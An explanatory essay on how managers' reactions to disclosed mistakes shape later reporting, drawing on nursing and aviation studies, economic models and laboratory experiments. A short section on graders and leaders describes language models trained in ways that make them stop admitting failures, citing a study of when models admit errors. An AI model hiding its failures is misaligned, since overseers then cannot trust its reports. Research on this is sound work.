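# How leaders' reactions to disclosed mistakes shape later reporting

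## What happens between a mistake and the next report

People who make a mistake at work are often the first to know about it, and they can often keep it to themselves. Researchers who study error reporting, mostly in hospitals and aviation, think that whether people speak up depends partly on what happened the last time somebody did.

A nurse might give a patient the wrong dose of a drug, notice the error an hour later and tell her manager at the nurses' station, where two colleagues can hear. The manager might ask how the mix-up happened, or might scold her. One nurse who was scolded said "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad", in Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, an account of hospital research by the organisational scholar Amy Edmondson. Either way, the nurse and both colleagues now know more about what happens to someone who admits a mistake on that ward.

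### The steps

The nurse has to notice the error and decide to report it before the manager can react. *Error Reporting in the Healthcare*, by Russo, Buonocore and Ferrara, uses a scheme from the management scholars Zhao and Olivera, who divide reporting into detecting the error, assessing the situation and responding. Tracing the effect of the manager's reaction means adding two later steps to this sequence. The manager reacts, and when the nurse and the witnesses later make mistakes of their own, they remember that reaction as they decide whether to report them.

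Many harm events go unreported because staff don't recognise them as harm. The inspector general of the US health department asked hospitals about harm to patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 49 percent of 266 harm events were absent from the hospitals' reporting and surveillance systems, and the status of another 16 percent was unclear. Staff had not considered 46 percent of the missed events to be harm. Narrow definitions were often the reason, according to the inspector general's own report, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. These figures don't measure disclosure, which here means telling someone with authority about a mistake one has made and could have kept quiet about, because not all harm events are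 mistakes and many mistakes harm nobody. But they do suggest that people often stay silent because they think there is nothing to report. Leaders may have some influence even here, since a ward that talks about errors presumably gets better at recognising them, but a kind reaction cannot by itself get people to report mistakes they haven't noticed.

The nurse who does notice a mistake has to weigh the harm she risks by reporting it against the good the report might do. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, proposed that people are likely to reveal an error if they believe that others will not reject them for it and that the team can use the information. In her survey of 51 teams at an office-furniture manufacturer, only the first belief was associated with more learning behaviour when she accounted for both. Her measure of the second was rather general,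 though, because it covered whether the team could achieve whatever it set out to do rather than what happens to a report. The psychologist James Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, added the extra work of reporting and a natural wish to forget the mistake as deterrents, but ranked lack of trust, and the fear of reprisals that comes with it, above both. Economists have modelled when people benefit from disclosing a mistake, and *The Honesty Penalty* (Sloof, Tait and van de Ven, 2026) is named after the extra punishment a person can expect for disclosing one rather than hiding it.

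The reaction to a mistake teaches people what to expect next time. Edmondson expected that once team members had seen people respond to their own and others' mistakes with appreciation and interest, most would conclude that a mistake does not lead to rejection. She also expected them to watch the leader more closely than they watch each other. If she is right, the two colleagues at the nurses' station learn from the reaction without taking any risk themselves. People can also learn from seeing someone punished. Mike O'Leary of British Airways and Sheryl Chappell of NASA, who both helped to run aviation reporting programmes, warned in a passage that Reason quotes that disciplining a single reporter could undermine trust and stop the flow of useful reports. This is a practitioners' warning, not a measurement, but it is consistent with the idea that people learn from reactions they witness.

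Witnesses may also see inconsistent reactions. Veterinarians surveyed in *Understanding error culture in veterinary medicine* complained of old mistakes being brought up in front of others, and of a practice where the verdict on an incident depended on who had caused it. A colleague in such a practice has to guess how she would be treated if she made a mistake.

An employee who misjudges how her manager would react and keeps quiet gets no new evidence about what would have happened if she had spoken up. Reason quotes a description of the same pattern in whole organisations, where people keep repeating whatever once spared them anxiety and do not test whether the original threat is still there. If individuals behave the same way, a change of manager could take a long time to affect reporting, because someone has to risk admitting a mistake before anyone can see how the new manager reacts.

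### Punishing, learning and doing nothing

A punitive response leaves the discloser worse off, through a sanction, a reprimand, humiliation or a mark on the record. One nurse described such responses to Edmondson: "You get put on trial!" A nurse on another team at the same hospital said that staff were never afraid to tell the manager about a mistake. She explained that mistakes were serious because the drugs were toxic, so her team's openness did not come from treating errors lightly.

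In a learning-oriented response, the leader uses the report to repair the damage and find the causes, and tells the discloser what came of it. This is close to what van Dyck and Sonnentag call error management, which assumes that nobody can prevent every error and focuses on limiting the bad consequences and increasing the good ones. Harvard Magazine retells a story about Thomas Watson, the president of IBM, who went through a $30,000 mistake in detail with the executive responsible. The executive expected to lose his job and wondered why Watson was dragging it out. Watson replied that the company had just spent the money educating him. The story suggests that careful questions may not be enough unless the discloser also learns what they are for.

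Often, though, the leader does nothing that the discloser can see. She isn't reprimanded, but she loses one of her reasons for speaking. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care* (Smit and Peddle, 2025) describes a small interview study of nine South Korean nurses, in which those who had written detailed reports of near misses and heard nothing back came to feel that such reporting was meaningless. There is reason to think this is common, since HHS OIG found that hospitals investigated few of the harm events they captured and made improvements after fewer still. Staff may still be thanked for a report that isn't investigated. But AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, describes an analysis of hospital surveys in which feedback about errors and organisational learning had the strongest association with staff's impression that colleagues reported often.

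Three other terms describe the conditions around these single events, and writers sometimes fail to distinguish them. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that members can admit mistakes, ask questions and disagree without being humiliated or punished. Edmondson defines it more broadly as a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking, and her survey includes the item "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you." She stressed that the belief is mostly tacit and that it does not mean permissiveness.

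Leader inclusiveness is the words and deeds by which a leader invites and appreciates others' contributions. Nembhard and Edmondson (2006) introduced the term in *Making it safe*, a study of neonatal intensive care units, and argued that inviting input without appreciating it would not be enough to help low-status staff overcome the barrier of rank. The three items in their measure cover whether physician leaders encourage nurses to take initiative, whether physicians ask other professions for input, and whether they value others' opinions equally. None covers how a physician reacts on hearing of a mistake, so a physician could in principle score well and still humiliate a nurse over a wrong dose.

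Just culture is a policy of not punishing honest mistakes while keeping sanctions for gross negligence and intent. The EU (2014) included it in its regulation on reporting in civil aviation, which protects front-line staff for acts "commensurate with their experience and training" but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Reason argued that a blanket amnesty would lack credibility with the workforce and offend natural justice, because a small proportion of unsafe acts are reckless or malicious. Smit and Peddle use the term more loosely, for a culture that applies no blame and rewards staff for speaking up. A hospital can also adopt a just culture policy while a particular manager goes on scolding people, and nurses will probably learn more from how that manager reacts than from the policy.

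### Whose mistake, and whose idea

The nurse in the example reports her own error. If she had reported a colleague's error, she might have risked her own record less and her friendships more. Reason writes that potential reporters worry about getting both themselves and their colleagues into trouble. In an Iranian study that Smit and Peddle reviewed, nurses would report a colleague only after a significant incident. If the nurse in the example had instead suggested a better way to label the drug cupboard, she would have had no failure to admit, but she might still have annoyed someone senior.

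A leader's reaction could plausibly affect these behaviours by different amounts, so a result for one may not hold for another. Some researchers study them separately. *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator* (Gold, Gronewold and Salterio, 2010) examined whether auditors would report errors they had discovered, and distinguished the auditors' own errors from their peers'. *Psychological Safety as a Mediator* (Lee and Dahinten, 2021) treated speaking up, withholding one's views and intending to report errors as separate outcomes among 526 South Korean nurses, and found inclusive leadership linked to each. Edmondson's "learning behavior" combines talking about errors with asking for help, seeking feedback and experimenting. Hospital incident systems also group different things together, since an incident can be any unintended event or unsafe condition, whoever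 caused it.

### Report counts and the reporting rate

Suppose the nurses on a ward make 100 mistakes in a year and disclose 30 percent of them, so their manager receives 30 reports. The next year, under a new manager, they make 80 mistakes and disclose 60 percent, so the manager receives 48 reports. Reports have risen by 60 percent while mistakes have fallen by 20 percent.

The number of reports equals the number of mistakes multiplied by the reporting rate, which is the share of mistakes that people disclose. Someone who sees only the reports cannot tell whether a change in their number comes from the mistakes or the reporting rate. A ward where nurses made 160 mistakes and still disclosed 30 percent of them would also have produced 48 reports. A manager who frightens staff into silence can make the number of reports fall, and may even get credit for the drop.

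Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, studied drug errors in eight hospital units. She expected the better-led units to have fewer errors, but detected error rates were higher where members thought more highly of their nurse manager and their unit. She interpreted this to mean that detected rates depend both on how many errors people make and on their willingness to report them, and that willingness may matter more where errors have serious consequences. Eight units is a small sample, and the rates alone cannot rule out that popular managers ran careless wards. However, nurses described fear in some units and trust in others, which makes her interpretation the more plausible one. According to *Psychological safety and patient safety*, a systematic review, reporting rates remain ambiguous in later work because a high rate may indicate openness, while a low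 one may indicate either good performance or fear.

Reason reports that the rate at which British Airways crews filed safety reports more than trebled between 1990 and 1995. The number of reports in the severe and high-risk categories fell by two-thirds between the first half of 1993 and the first half of 1995. These figures are encouraging because they are consistent with crews reporting more and flying more safely, but they cover different periods and both come from the reports themselves. The airline also had a programme that scanned flight data recorders for events outside safe norms, whether or not a pilot reported them. Matching pilots' reports against those events would come much closer to measuring the share of events that pilots reported.

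Few workplaces have an independent record of mistakes, such as a flight recorder, and estimates of the reporting rate vary widely. Smit and Peddle cite figures of 22 to 39 percent for the United Kingdom and 40 to 50 percent for the United States, as well as studies in which clinicians reported only 1 to 3 percent of cases. Differences in what each team counted as an incident probably explain as much of this variation as differences in how frank the staff were.

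So most researchers measure something easier, commonly report counts or stated intention. Report counts record what people did, but they leave out every mistake that nobody reported. To measure intention, Russo and colleagues asked 188 Italian nurses to imagine that a patient had received an antibiotic from a class to which the patient had a documented allergy, and to rate how likely they were to report errors at three levels of harm. The scenario tells the nurses about the error, so they do not have to notice it, and no manager is waiting to hear about it. Stated intention to report can be much higher than actual reporting. Among the studies that Smit and Peddle reviewed, 68 percent of nurses in a Saudi oncology setting agreed that they would report errors, whereas in Iranian critical care 71 percent of the nurses who had experienced an adverse event had not reported it. The gap between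 these figures is only suggestive because they come from different nurses in different countries, but a Jordanian study in the same review also found a discrepancy between intending to report and reporting.

The remaining substitute is perceived safety, or a related impression such as how often staff think their colleagues report. Questionnaire answers can show that staff find a ward less frightening, but not whether anyone then disclosed a mistake they would otherwise have hidden. Staff may also feel safe on a ward where they seldom recognise their errors.

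### Graders and leaders

AI training has a rough counterpart to the leader's reaction. During training, a grader (a program, another model or a person) scores a model's outputs, and the training procedure adjusts the model towards outputs that score higher. A low score on an answer that admits failure can therefore make such admissions rarer, much as a scolding can make a nurse less open about mistakes. The comparison may fail because the score changes the model directly, whether or not the model feels or believes anything.

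In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained language models on tasks such as arithmetic puzzles and rewarded only success at the task. Unlike the nurse, who might escape a reprimand by keeping quiet, a model could not escape a low score that way, because the grader checked every answer. The low score could still penalise the words that admitted the failure, although those words had not caused it. Feng and colleagues also had to separate checking the answer, beginning a report and completing the admission, steps much like the nurse's. When a model stayed silent, they could not tell whether it had failed to recognise the error or had recognised it without saying so.

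## When admitting a mistake pays: the theory

Economists treat the decision to admit a mistake as a comparison of costs. The nurse who gave the wrong dose expects some cost from her manager's reaction if she speaks up. If she keeps quiet, someone may discover the mistake anyway, and she gives up whatever she would have gained from an early repair. On this view she discloses the mistake if

expected cost of the reaction < (chance of discovery × cost of discovery) + her share of the benefit of repair

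Suppose a harsh reaction from her manager would cause an employee 30 units of unpleasantness, and a kind one would cause none. If she thinks her manager is harsh 25 percent of the time, the expected unpleasantness of disclosing a mistake is 7.5. Suppose also that a hidden mistake has a 20 percent chance of coming to light, which would cause her 40 units. The expected unpleasantness of hiding it is then 8. If she would also lose her share of the benefit of repair, worth 2, hiding leaves her worse off by 10 in total. Since disclosing leaves her worse off by only 7.5, she discloses.

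In this example the honesty penalty is 7.5 minus 8, or −0.5, so she gains slightly from being honest even before anyone repairs anything. In general, she discloses whenever the honesty penalty is smaller than her share of the benefit. Her share may be small even when the total benefit is large, because most of the benefit goes to the patient and affects her decision only as far as she cares about the patient.

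### Two workers and a manager

The inequality takes the manager's reaction as given. Sloof and colleagues derive that reaction from what the manager knows and how he feels about it. Their model has a manager and two workers. Each worker makes a mistake with probability m, learns privately whether she has made one, and decides whether to disclose it.

The manager then chooses between two projects. The ambitious project pays everyone on the team S if it succeeds and F if it fails. It always fails if either worker made a mistake, and if neither did, it succeeds with probability q. The backup project pays everyone B regardless. B is more than F but less than the ambitious project pays on average when neither worker made a mistake, so the manager wants the backup only if a worker made one. Because the ambitious project can also fail through bad luck, a failure does not prove that anyone hid a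 mistake.

Once the result is in, the manager can dock each worker's pay at no cost to himself. The amount he takes from a worker is

P = u × b × (S − F) − v × h × G

The first part is blame. In the model, the manager's frustration comes from S − F, the gap between success and failure. The worker's share of responsibility is b, which is 1 if only she made a mistake and a half if both workers did. When the manager cannot tell who made a mistake, he averages over the possibilities. The weight u measures how strongly he acts on blame.

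The second part is credit for honesty. G is what each team member gained from the disclosure. It equals B − F if the manager would otherwise have chosen the ambitious project, and zero if the disclosure changed nothing. The worker's share of the credit, h, is 1 if she alone disclosed, a half if both did, and zero if she was silent. The weight v measures how much the manager values honesty.

As an example, let m = 0.5 and q = 0.8, and suppose workers disclose a share r = 0.66 of their mistakes. Let S = 10, F = 2 and B = 4. These values are close to those in the low-stakes version of Sloof and colleagues' first laboratory experiment. The weights u and v are both 0.1, chosen only for illustration.

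If one worker discloses a mistake and the other says nothing, the manager has to guess whether the silent one is hiding a mistake too. Half of all workers make no mistake and another 17 percent hide one, so about a quarter of silent workers (17 out of 67) are hiding something. The discloser's share of the blame is therefore 0.87, and her colleague's is 0.13. If both are silent and the ambitious project fails, the manager can infer an 80 percent chance that at least one of them made a mistake, and each worker's share of the blame is half of that, or 0.40.

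| Situation | Blame share b | Honesty share h | Punishment P | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole discloser | 0.87 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Her silent colleague | 0.13 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Each of two disclosers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Each of two silent workers, after a failure | 0.40 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

The sole discloser receives blame of 0.1 × 0.87 × 8 ≈ 0.70 and credit of 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.20, so blame exceeds credit by about 0.50.

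Disclosure lowers the team's total punishment from 0.64 to 0.60. It makes the manager certain that somebody made a mistake, which adds 0.16 to the total blame, but the credit for honesty takes off 0.20. Disclosure also shifts blame within the team. If a worker discloses while her colleague stays silent, her own punishment rises by 0.18 and her colleague's falls by 0.22. A manager who looked only at the totals could sincerely believe that he rewards honesty, while each worker found that disclosing increased her own punishment.

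This split depends on the weights. With u at 0.1, it arises when v is between about 0.08 and 0.19. A manager who gives honesty less weight, with v below about 0.08, punishes the whole team more after a disclosure. If v is above about 0.21, the average honesty penalty turns into a reward.

Even with the penalty, hiding does not pay in this example. A worker who has made a mistake ends up with the following amounts, after punishment:

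| | Colleague discloses | Colleague says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| She discloses | 3.70 | 3.50 |
| She hides it | 3.90 | 1.68 |

Her best outcome is for her colleague to disclose while she keeps quiet. But if both keep quiet, she loses far more than the punishment she avoided. Silence is better for her only if she is at least about 90 percent sure that her colleague will disclose, and her colleague makes a mistake only half the time. Averaged over what her colleague might do, the honesty penalty is about 0.19, while the expected benefit from repair is 1.34. So if workers in such a team often hide mistakes, either the manager's weights are much larger than 0.1 or the workers care about something that isn't in the formula, such as looking competent.

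They may also have settled into a different pattern. Suppose the manager believes that workers never disclose anything. He then learns nothing from silence, and the chance that both workers did their tasks correctly is only 25 percent. The ambitious project would pay 3.6 on average, so he always picks the backup, which pays 4. A disclosure would not change his choice. A worker who made one would get blame and no credit, so the workers are right to keep quiet, and the manager's belief is correct.

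With the same people, payoffs and weights, everyone could instead disclose every mistake, and average pay before punishment would be 5.1. Sloof and colleagues show that both patterns can be stable. In the example, the manager will read silence as good news only if he believes that workers disclose at least about 21 percent of their mistakes. I think this is the model's most useful result for anyone taking over a silent team, because a milder temper alone would not make a report useful.

 

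The model also predicts that people will hide mistakes most when the lost opportunity is largest. If S rises from 10 to 20, the extra punishment for being the only one to disclose grows from 0.18 to 0.65, but the repair is still worth only 2. The laboratory experiments did not support this prediction.

### Whether leniency invites carelessness

An obvious objection to going easy on people who admit mistakes is that they will take less care. The model above cannot show whether this is true, because its workers make mistakes at a fixed rate however the manager behaves.

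Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, studied a setting where people can choose whether to cause harm, with environmental and safety regulation as examples. Suppose a regulator fines firms 1,000 for a spill and catches 20 percent of those that spill. A firm that doesn't report a spill expects to pay 200. If the regulator charges firms that report themselves slightly less, say 195, a firm that has had a spill does better to report it. Firms still have almost as much reason to be careful as before, because they now expect a spill to cost them 195 instead of 200.

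Kaplow and Shavell identify two advantages of such a scheme. The regulator saves money because it does not have to detect the firms that report themselves, and those firms pay a known penalty instead of risking the full fine. The discount is large compared with the full fine, but it barely weakens deterrence because most firms that stay silent would never have paid the full fine.

The argument assumes that the firm knows it has caused a spill and has a fairly accurate idea of the odds of detection. If it believes that the regulator catches only 5 percent of spills, it expects silence to cost 50 and will not pay 195 to report. The regulator also has to keep looking for unreported spills, since the threat of detection makes the lower charge attractive, and it has to keep its promise once the firm has reported. A manager who has just heard about a wrong dose may find it harder to keep such a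 promise than a regulator with a published schedule of fines, and he cannot make a reprimand exactly one-fifth as severe as a dismissal.

By the same reasoning, the penalty for admitting a mistake must be very small if the mistake would almost certainly go undiscovered. If a nurse's error has a 2 percent chance of being discovered, and the penalty on discovery is 1,000, she is better off admitting it only if the penalty for doing so is less than 20. This small penalty need not make her more careless, because the threat of punishment already gave her little reason to be careful.

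### Paying for bad news

Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, asked how an employer should pay an employee who learns early that a project may fail. The employee decides how hard to work on the project, privately learns how likely it is to succeed, and then reports this to the employer, who may cancel it. Forecasting a failure is a little different from admitting a mistake, but the employee has a similar reason to keep quiet.

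The best contract in their model pays most for success, less for a warning that leads to cancellation, and least for a failure that came without warning. The employer chooses a cutoff for the chance of success, below which an employee should give a warning. The bonus for a warning equals the bonus for success multiplied by that cutoff. If the cutoff is 30 percent and success earns a bonus of 1,000, a warning earns 300. An employee who privately thinks the project has a 20 percent chance of success expects 200 from staying quiet, so she gives the warning. If she thinks the chance is 40 percent, she expects 400 and carries on with the project.

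Paying for warnings weakens the incentive to work, since an employee who slacks off will get bad news and collect the 300 more often. To keep her working hard, the employer must also raise the bonus for success. The worry about leniency is therefore partly right, but Levitt and Snyder trace the problem to what the employer does with the news. If he cancels the project, he loses the final result, which would have told him something about how hard she worked. If he instead licenses another firm's technology as insurance and lets the project run, he still gets that evidence, and honest warnings cost him nothing extra.

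The employer therefore does best to promise in advance to let some projects continue even though he expects them to lose money. If he cannot make that promise credible, he may be better off not seeking warnings. Repairing a mistake may create a similar difficulty, because a manager who steps in early never sees what would have happened otherwise.

Levitt and Snyder had no systematic data to test the model, but they suggested some practices that fit it. Honour codes often promise milder punishment to people who come forward. Under *kaizen*, the Japanese practice of continuous improvement, workers find problems and develop their own solutions, so raising a problem does not lead the boss to take over the work. They also described police departments where punishments are severe and bad news rarely reaches superiors, and suggested that chiefs may gain relatively little from hearing it.

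Sloof and colleagues point out that rewarding honesty too much would tempt workers to report mistakes that never happened, or to make mistakes on purpose. Their model excludes false reports by assumption. In the worked example, the only worker to disclose a mistake would receive a net bonus once v passed about 0.35. A small bonus would not be worth a deliberate mistake, because the worker would lose her chance of earning 10, but an employee on a fixed salary might have less to lose.

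Rewards can also distort what people look for. *When and How to Reward Bad News* (Kuvalekar and Ravi, 2018) models an employee who divides her time between seeking proof that a project will work and seeking a fatal flaw, and who draws a wage for as long as the search lasts. Everyone sees whatever she finds, so she cannot hide a flaw, but she can avoid looking for one. If the reward for finding a flaw is worth less than her continued wage, she puts off looking for one until she has to look to keep the employer from giving up on the project. If the reward is too large, she may spend too long looking for flaws.

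Kuvalekar and Ravi found that the employer should either pay nothing for bad news or pay the same as for good news. Paying for bad news can make sense when the project looks promising at the outset, because the employer then expects to pay for it less often, but not when the project looks doubtful. They set aside the possibility of an employee fabricating bad news or sabotaging the project.

### Learning from a handful of reactions

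People in these models know the rewards and punishments they face, or can work them out. In a real workplace, people often have to estimate them from a few incidents. Suppose the nurse has seen her manager react to four admitted mistakes, kindly three times and harshly once. If she goes by the proportions alone, she expects a harsh reaction 25 percent of the time. If the manager then reacts harshly to a fifth, her estimate rises to 40 percent.

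With the numbers from the start of this section, that is enough to stop her from reporting, because the expected loss from disclosing rises from 7.5 to 12 while the other side of the comparison stays at 10. If she kept reporting, three kind reactions in a row would bring her estimate back to 25 percent. Once she stops, she sees no reactions to her own reports, so her estimate stays at 40 percent.

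The second harsh reaction may have been bad luck. If the manager really is harsh a quarter of the time, a quarter of the nurses with this nurse's history would get a harsh reaction to their next report and stop reporting, even though the manager had not changed.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one either. People repeat what has gone well and avoid what has gone badly, so they tend to reject options that at first look worse than they are. The opposite error is easier to correct, because a nurse who wrongly expects kindness will report a mistake, get a scolding and learn from it. The errors that last are therefore more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic. Denrell and March found that slower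 or less precise learning reduces this bias but also makes people persist longer with bad options.

This can happen even if a person doesn't stop reporting altogether. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that trying something less often after a bad start is enough. In his example, a learner twice samples an option whose payoffs have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the first two payoffs average above zero, the learner samples it ten more times, and otherwise only once more. The learner's final average has an expected value of −0.14, and about 59 percent of such learners end up with a negative average.

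This happens because later experience dilutes a good start more than a bad one. A learner whose first two payoffs average +1 can expect a final average of about 0.17 after ten more samples, while one whose first two average −1 can expect −0.67 after one more. By analogy, a nurse who reports only her most serious mistakes after a scolding would still learn too slowly that her manager is usually reasonable.

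Denrell also considered learners who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and so allow for the size of their sample. These learners are correct on average, but when payoffs and prior beliefs follow normal distributions, most still end up too pessimistic and a minority too optimistic. For learners who simply average what they have seen, the bias fades with experience, but this may take a long time for someone who makes only a few reportable mistakes a year.

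The mathematics of the effect is more certain than its match to real behaviour. Denrell considers the experimental support good, and notes that psychologists have used the effect to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. Fujikawa wrote in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* that earlier research on decisions from experience had reached mixed conclusions. A language model can lose the habit of admitting failure in a loosely similar way, because training cannot reward admissions that no longer appear in its sampled outputs.

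The effect should be weaker where people can see what happens to others who report mistakes. But the nurse can't see this if the manager handles every mistake in private, or if her colleagues have stopped reporting too.

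## Experiments on blame and hidden mistakes

In a laboratory, researchers can record every mistake, including the ones people hide, so they can measure the reporting rate instead of guessing it from the number of reports. Few have done so, and when Sloof and colleagues wrote up three studies in July 2026, they knew of only one other experiment on what leads people to disclose or hide a mistake when money depends on it.

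### A mechanic's bonus

One of the three was a vignette study in which Sloof and colleagues asked 243 Americans to imagine supervising a small drinks factory whose profit depends on a bottling machine. The machine breaks down from ordinary wear on about two days in ten. It also breaks down if the mechanic uses the wrong oil, an easy mistake because two of the bottles look alike. He notices the mistake when he puts the bottle back. If he reports it, a technician can fix the machine and the factory still makes $400. If he says nothing, production stops, the factory makes nothing, and the supervisor cannot tell whether the cause was oil or wear.

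Some participants read that a smooth day earns the factory $600, and others that it earns $10,000. Each participant set the mechanic's bonus in three cases, knowing that the average bonus was $1,000. The mean bonuses were as follows:

| Case | $600 on a smooth day | $10,000 on a smooth day |
|---|---|---|
| The machine runs smoothly | $1,185 | $1,233 |
| The mechanic reports the wrong oil | $874 | $674 |
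| The machine breaks down and nobody reported an error | $408 | $377 |

A mechanic who admits to using the wrong oil gets a below-average bonus, but it is still larger than if he had kept quiet, by $466 when the stakes are low and $297 when they are high.

Participants assigned more blame for a mistake when it wasted a larger opportunity, in line with the model. Average blame for a reported mistake rose from 4.6 to 5.2 on a nine-point scale, and the bonus fell by $200. Higher stakes had little effect on how participants rated the mechanic's overall performance or whether they would hire him again.

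Participants in the bottom row of the table did not know that the mechanic had hidden anything, so they were reacting to an unexplained breakdown that might have been bad luck. The mechanic's report also saved the factory $400, so the study cannot separate a reward for honesty from a reward for saving money. No one gained or lost anything from the participants' answers.

### Two workers and real money

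In their laboratory experiments, Sloof and colleagues recreated the team from their model, with one manager and two workers. The first experiment had 264 participants, with an average age of 20. In each round, the workers had 60 to 75 seconds to complete 20 small tasks. Some were sums, and others were versions of the Stroop task, in which the word "gray" might appear in blue ink and the worker has to click either the colour of the ink or the colour the word names. The tasks look easy, and the managers saw them with the correct answers, so they had some reason to think a careful worker would get them right. But a single wrong click or running out of time counted as a mistake, and workers made a mistake in 51 percent of rounds.

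The rest of each round followed the model, with disclosures going to both the manager and the colleague. If the ambitious project succeeded, it paid each team member €10 in the low-stakes version and €20 in the high-stakes version. If it failed, it paid each of them €2. It failed one time in five even when neither worker had made a mistake. The backup paid €4. The manager could then take up to €2 in total from the two workers. Everyone saw these punishments, but hidden mistakes were never revealed.

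Workers hid 34 percent of their mistakes. This cost teams money because managers responded sensibly to what they heard, and about 95 percent of the time chose the backup after a disclosure and the ambitious project after silence. Before punishments, members of teams that disclosed a mistake earned an average of €3.88, compared with €2.17 for members of teams that only hid mistakes.

About 70 percent of the managers took the full €2 at least once, so the limit might have kept some of them from taking more. In a second experiment, with 144 new participants, the researchers raised the limit to €12 and widened the gap between low and high stakes. They also lowered the payoff of a failed project to zero and that of the backup to €2, which left the benefit of a repair at €2.

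| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff of a successful ambitious project | €10 or €20 | €8 or €40 |
| Share of mistakes hidden | 34% | 43% |
| Share hidden at low and high stakes | 33% and 35% | 42% and 44% |
| Mean punishment of a sole discloser | €0.54 | €1.99 |
| Mean punishment of her silent colleague, if he too had made a mistake | €0.09 | €0.50 |
| Average honesty penalty | €0.18 | €0.17 (not significant) |
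| Honesty penalty at low and high stakes | €0.22 and €0.13 | €0.27 and €0.08 |

In both experiments, managers punished the team less in total when a worker disclosed a mistake. In the first, they took €0.84 from the two workers together after an unexplained failure and €0.60 after a disclosure. However, when only one worker disclosed, that worker bore about 85 percent of the team's punishment.

Honesty cost her less than the gap between €0.54 and €0.09 suggests, because she had no control over whether her colleague disclosed. If both kept quiet, each could expect to lose about €0.42, so disclosing alone cost her roughly 12 cents more. If he disclosed, joining him raised her punishment by about 21 cents, from €0.09 to about €0.30. These rough estimates are consistent with the average honesty penalty of €0.18 that Sloof and colleagues calculated from the full data.

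In the second experiment the penalty was about the same size, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out either a larger penalty or a reward. Managers made little use of their greater power. They punished nobody half of the time even after an unexplained failure. When a disclosure led them to choose the backup, they imposed the maximum punishment only 7 percent of the time.

In the second experiment, male managers were harsher than female managers, taking €2.14 on average compared with €0.87, but the extra punishment for disclosing did not differ between them.

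### Stakes, stable teams and time

Unlike the people who judged the mechanic, the laboratory managers did not punish disclosed mistakes more when the stakes were higher, and workers did not hide more mistakes. In the first experiment, the regression estimate of the effect on hiding was less than 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 2.6 points, so an increase of more than about 6 points is unlikely.

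It isn't clear why the vignette produced a different result. The stakes differed about seventeenfold in the vignette, compared with twofold and fivefold in the laboratory. But the laboratory managers lost real money when a project failed, which one might expect to make them angrier. Sloof and colleagues suggest that managers may see a larger loss as a worse outcome without thinking the worker more at fault, though they did not test this.

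They also expected managers who kept the same workers to be more lenient toward those who disclosed mistakes, because a reputation for leniency would bring the managers more information later. In the first experiment, some teams stayed together for ten rounds and others changed every round. Workers hid 36 percent of mistakes in the stable teams and 32 percent in the changing ones, and the honesty penalties were almost identical. The difference in hiding is not significant, but this result is less certain than the one on stakes, because the data are still compatible with stable teams reducing hiding by up to about 8 points. Ten rounds among strangers at computer screens may also be too few for a manager to build a reputation. Managers and workers could not talk about what they expected of each other, which is probably how many real leaders would build one.

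Across both experiments, workers hid roughly 30 percent of their mistakes at the start of a ten-round block and 45 percent by the end. The honesty penalty in the first experiment stayed level over the same rounds, so managers had not become more hostile to disclosure. Financial incentives cannot easily explain the increase either. Workers improved at the tasks, and the share who made a mistake fell from 80 percent in the first round to about 45 percent from the fifth round on. A worker who made a mistake late in a block could therefore rely less on her colleague to warn the manager, so her own disclosure was worth more.

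The hot stove effect would produce this kind of drift, though it should be fairly weak here because workers could also see how managers treated their colleagues. Perhaps mistakes became more embarrassing as fewer people made them, or perhaps the people still making them in later rounds had been more inclined to hide them from the start.

Sloof and colleagues found that 49 percent of managers punished workers more for a disclosed mistake than for an unexplained failure. Another 35 percent did the reverse, treating silence with suspicion, and 16 percent never punished anyone. If these reactions shape later disclosure, the effect would be expected in the stable teams, where workers could get to know their manager's habits. Workers in those teams hid 36 percent of mistakes under managers who punished disclosers more, and 33 percent under each of the other two types. The difference is in the expected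 direction but far from significant. The comparison includes only 40 managers, four of whom never punished.

### Why hide a mistake when telling pays?

As in the worked example, workers did not gain financially by hiding mistakes. In the first experiment, the repair that followed a disclosure was worth about €1.33 to the worker on average, after accounting for the chance that her colleague would disclose anyway, while the honesty penalty was only €0.18.

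Sloof and colleagues calculate that a worker would have gained by leaving disclosure to her colleague only if she was at least 93 percent sure that he would disclose. On average, workers said they expected colleagues to make mistakes in 65 percent of rounds and disclose 57 percent of them, which implies only about a 37 percent chance that a colleague would disclose in a given round.

A minority could hold extreme beliefs that the averages don't show. The second experiment is a better check, because participants earned money for accurate guesses about how much others disclosed. A free-rider should hide more mistakes when she expects others to disclose theirs. Instead, workers who expected more disclosure from others disclosed more themselves, with a correlation of 0.57. They may have thought it unfair to own up when nobody else did. But the researchers asked for these guesses after each block,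 so workers who had hidden their mistakes may have justified it by telling themselves that everyone does the same.

Sloof and colleagues lean towards the explanation that people want to look capable. They infer this from the failure of the other explanations and from earlier research in which image affected behaviour even in anonymous laboratories. They did not show it directly, because neither experiment varied who would learn of a disclosure. Workers who overestimated the punishment would also hide too much, and the belief questions did not test for this because they covered only how often workers made and disclosed mistakes. The evidence against this alternative is that workers saw the actual punishments in every round and hid more mistakes as they gained experience.

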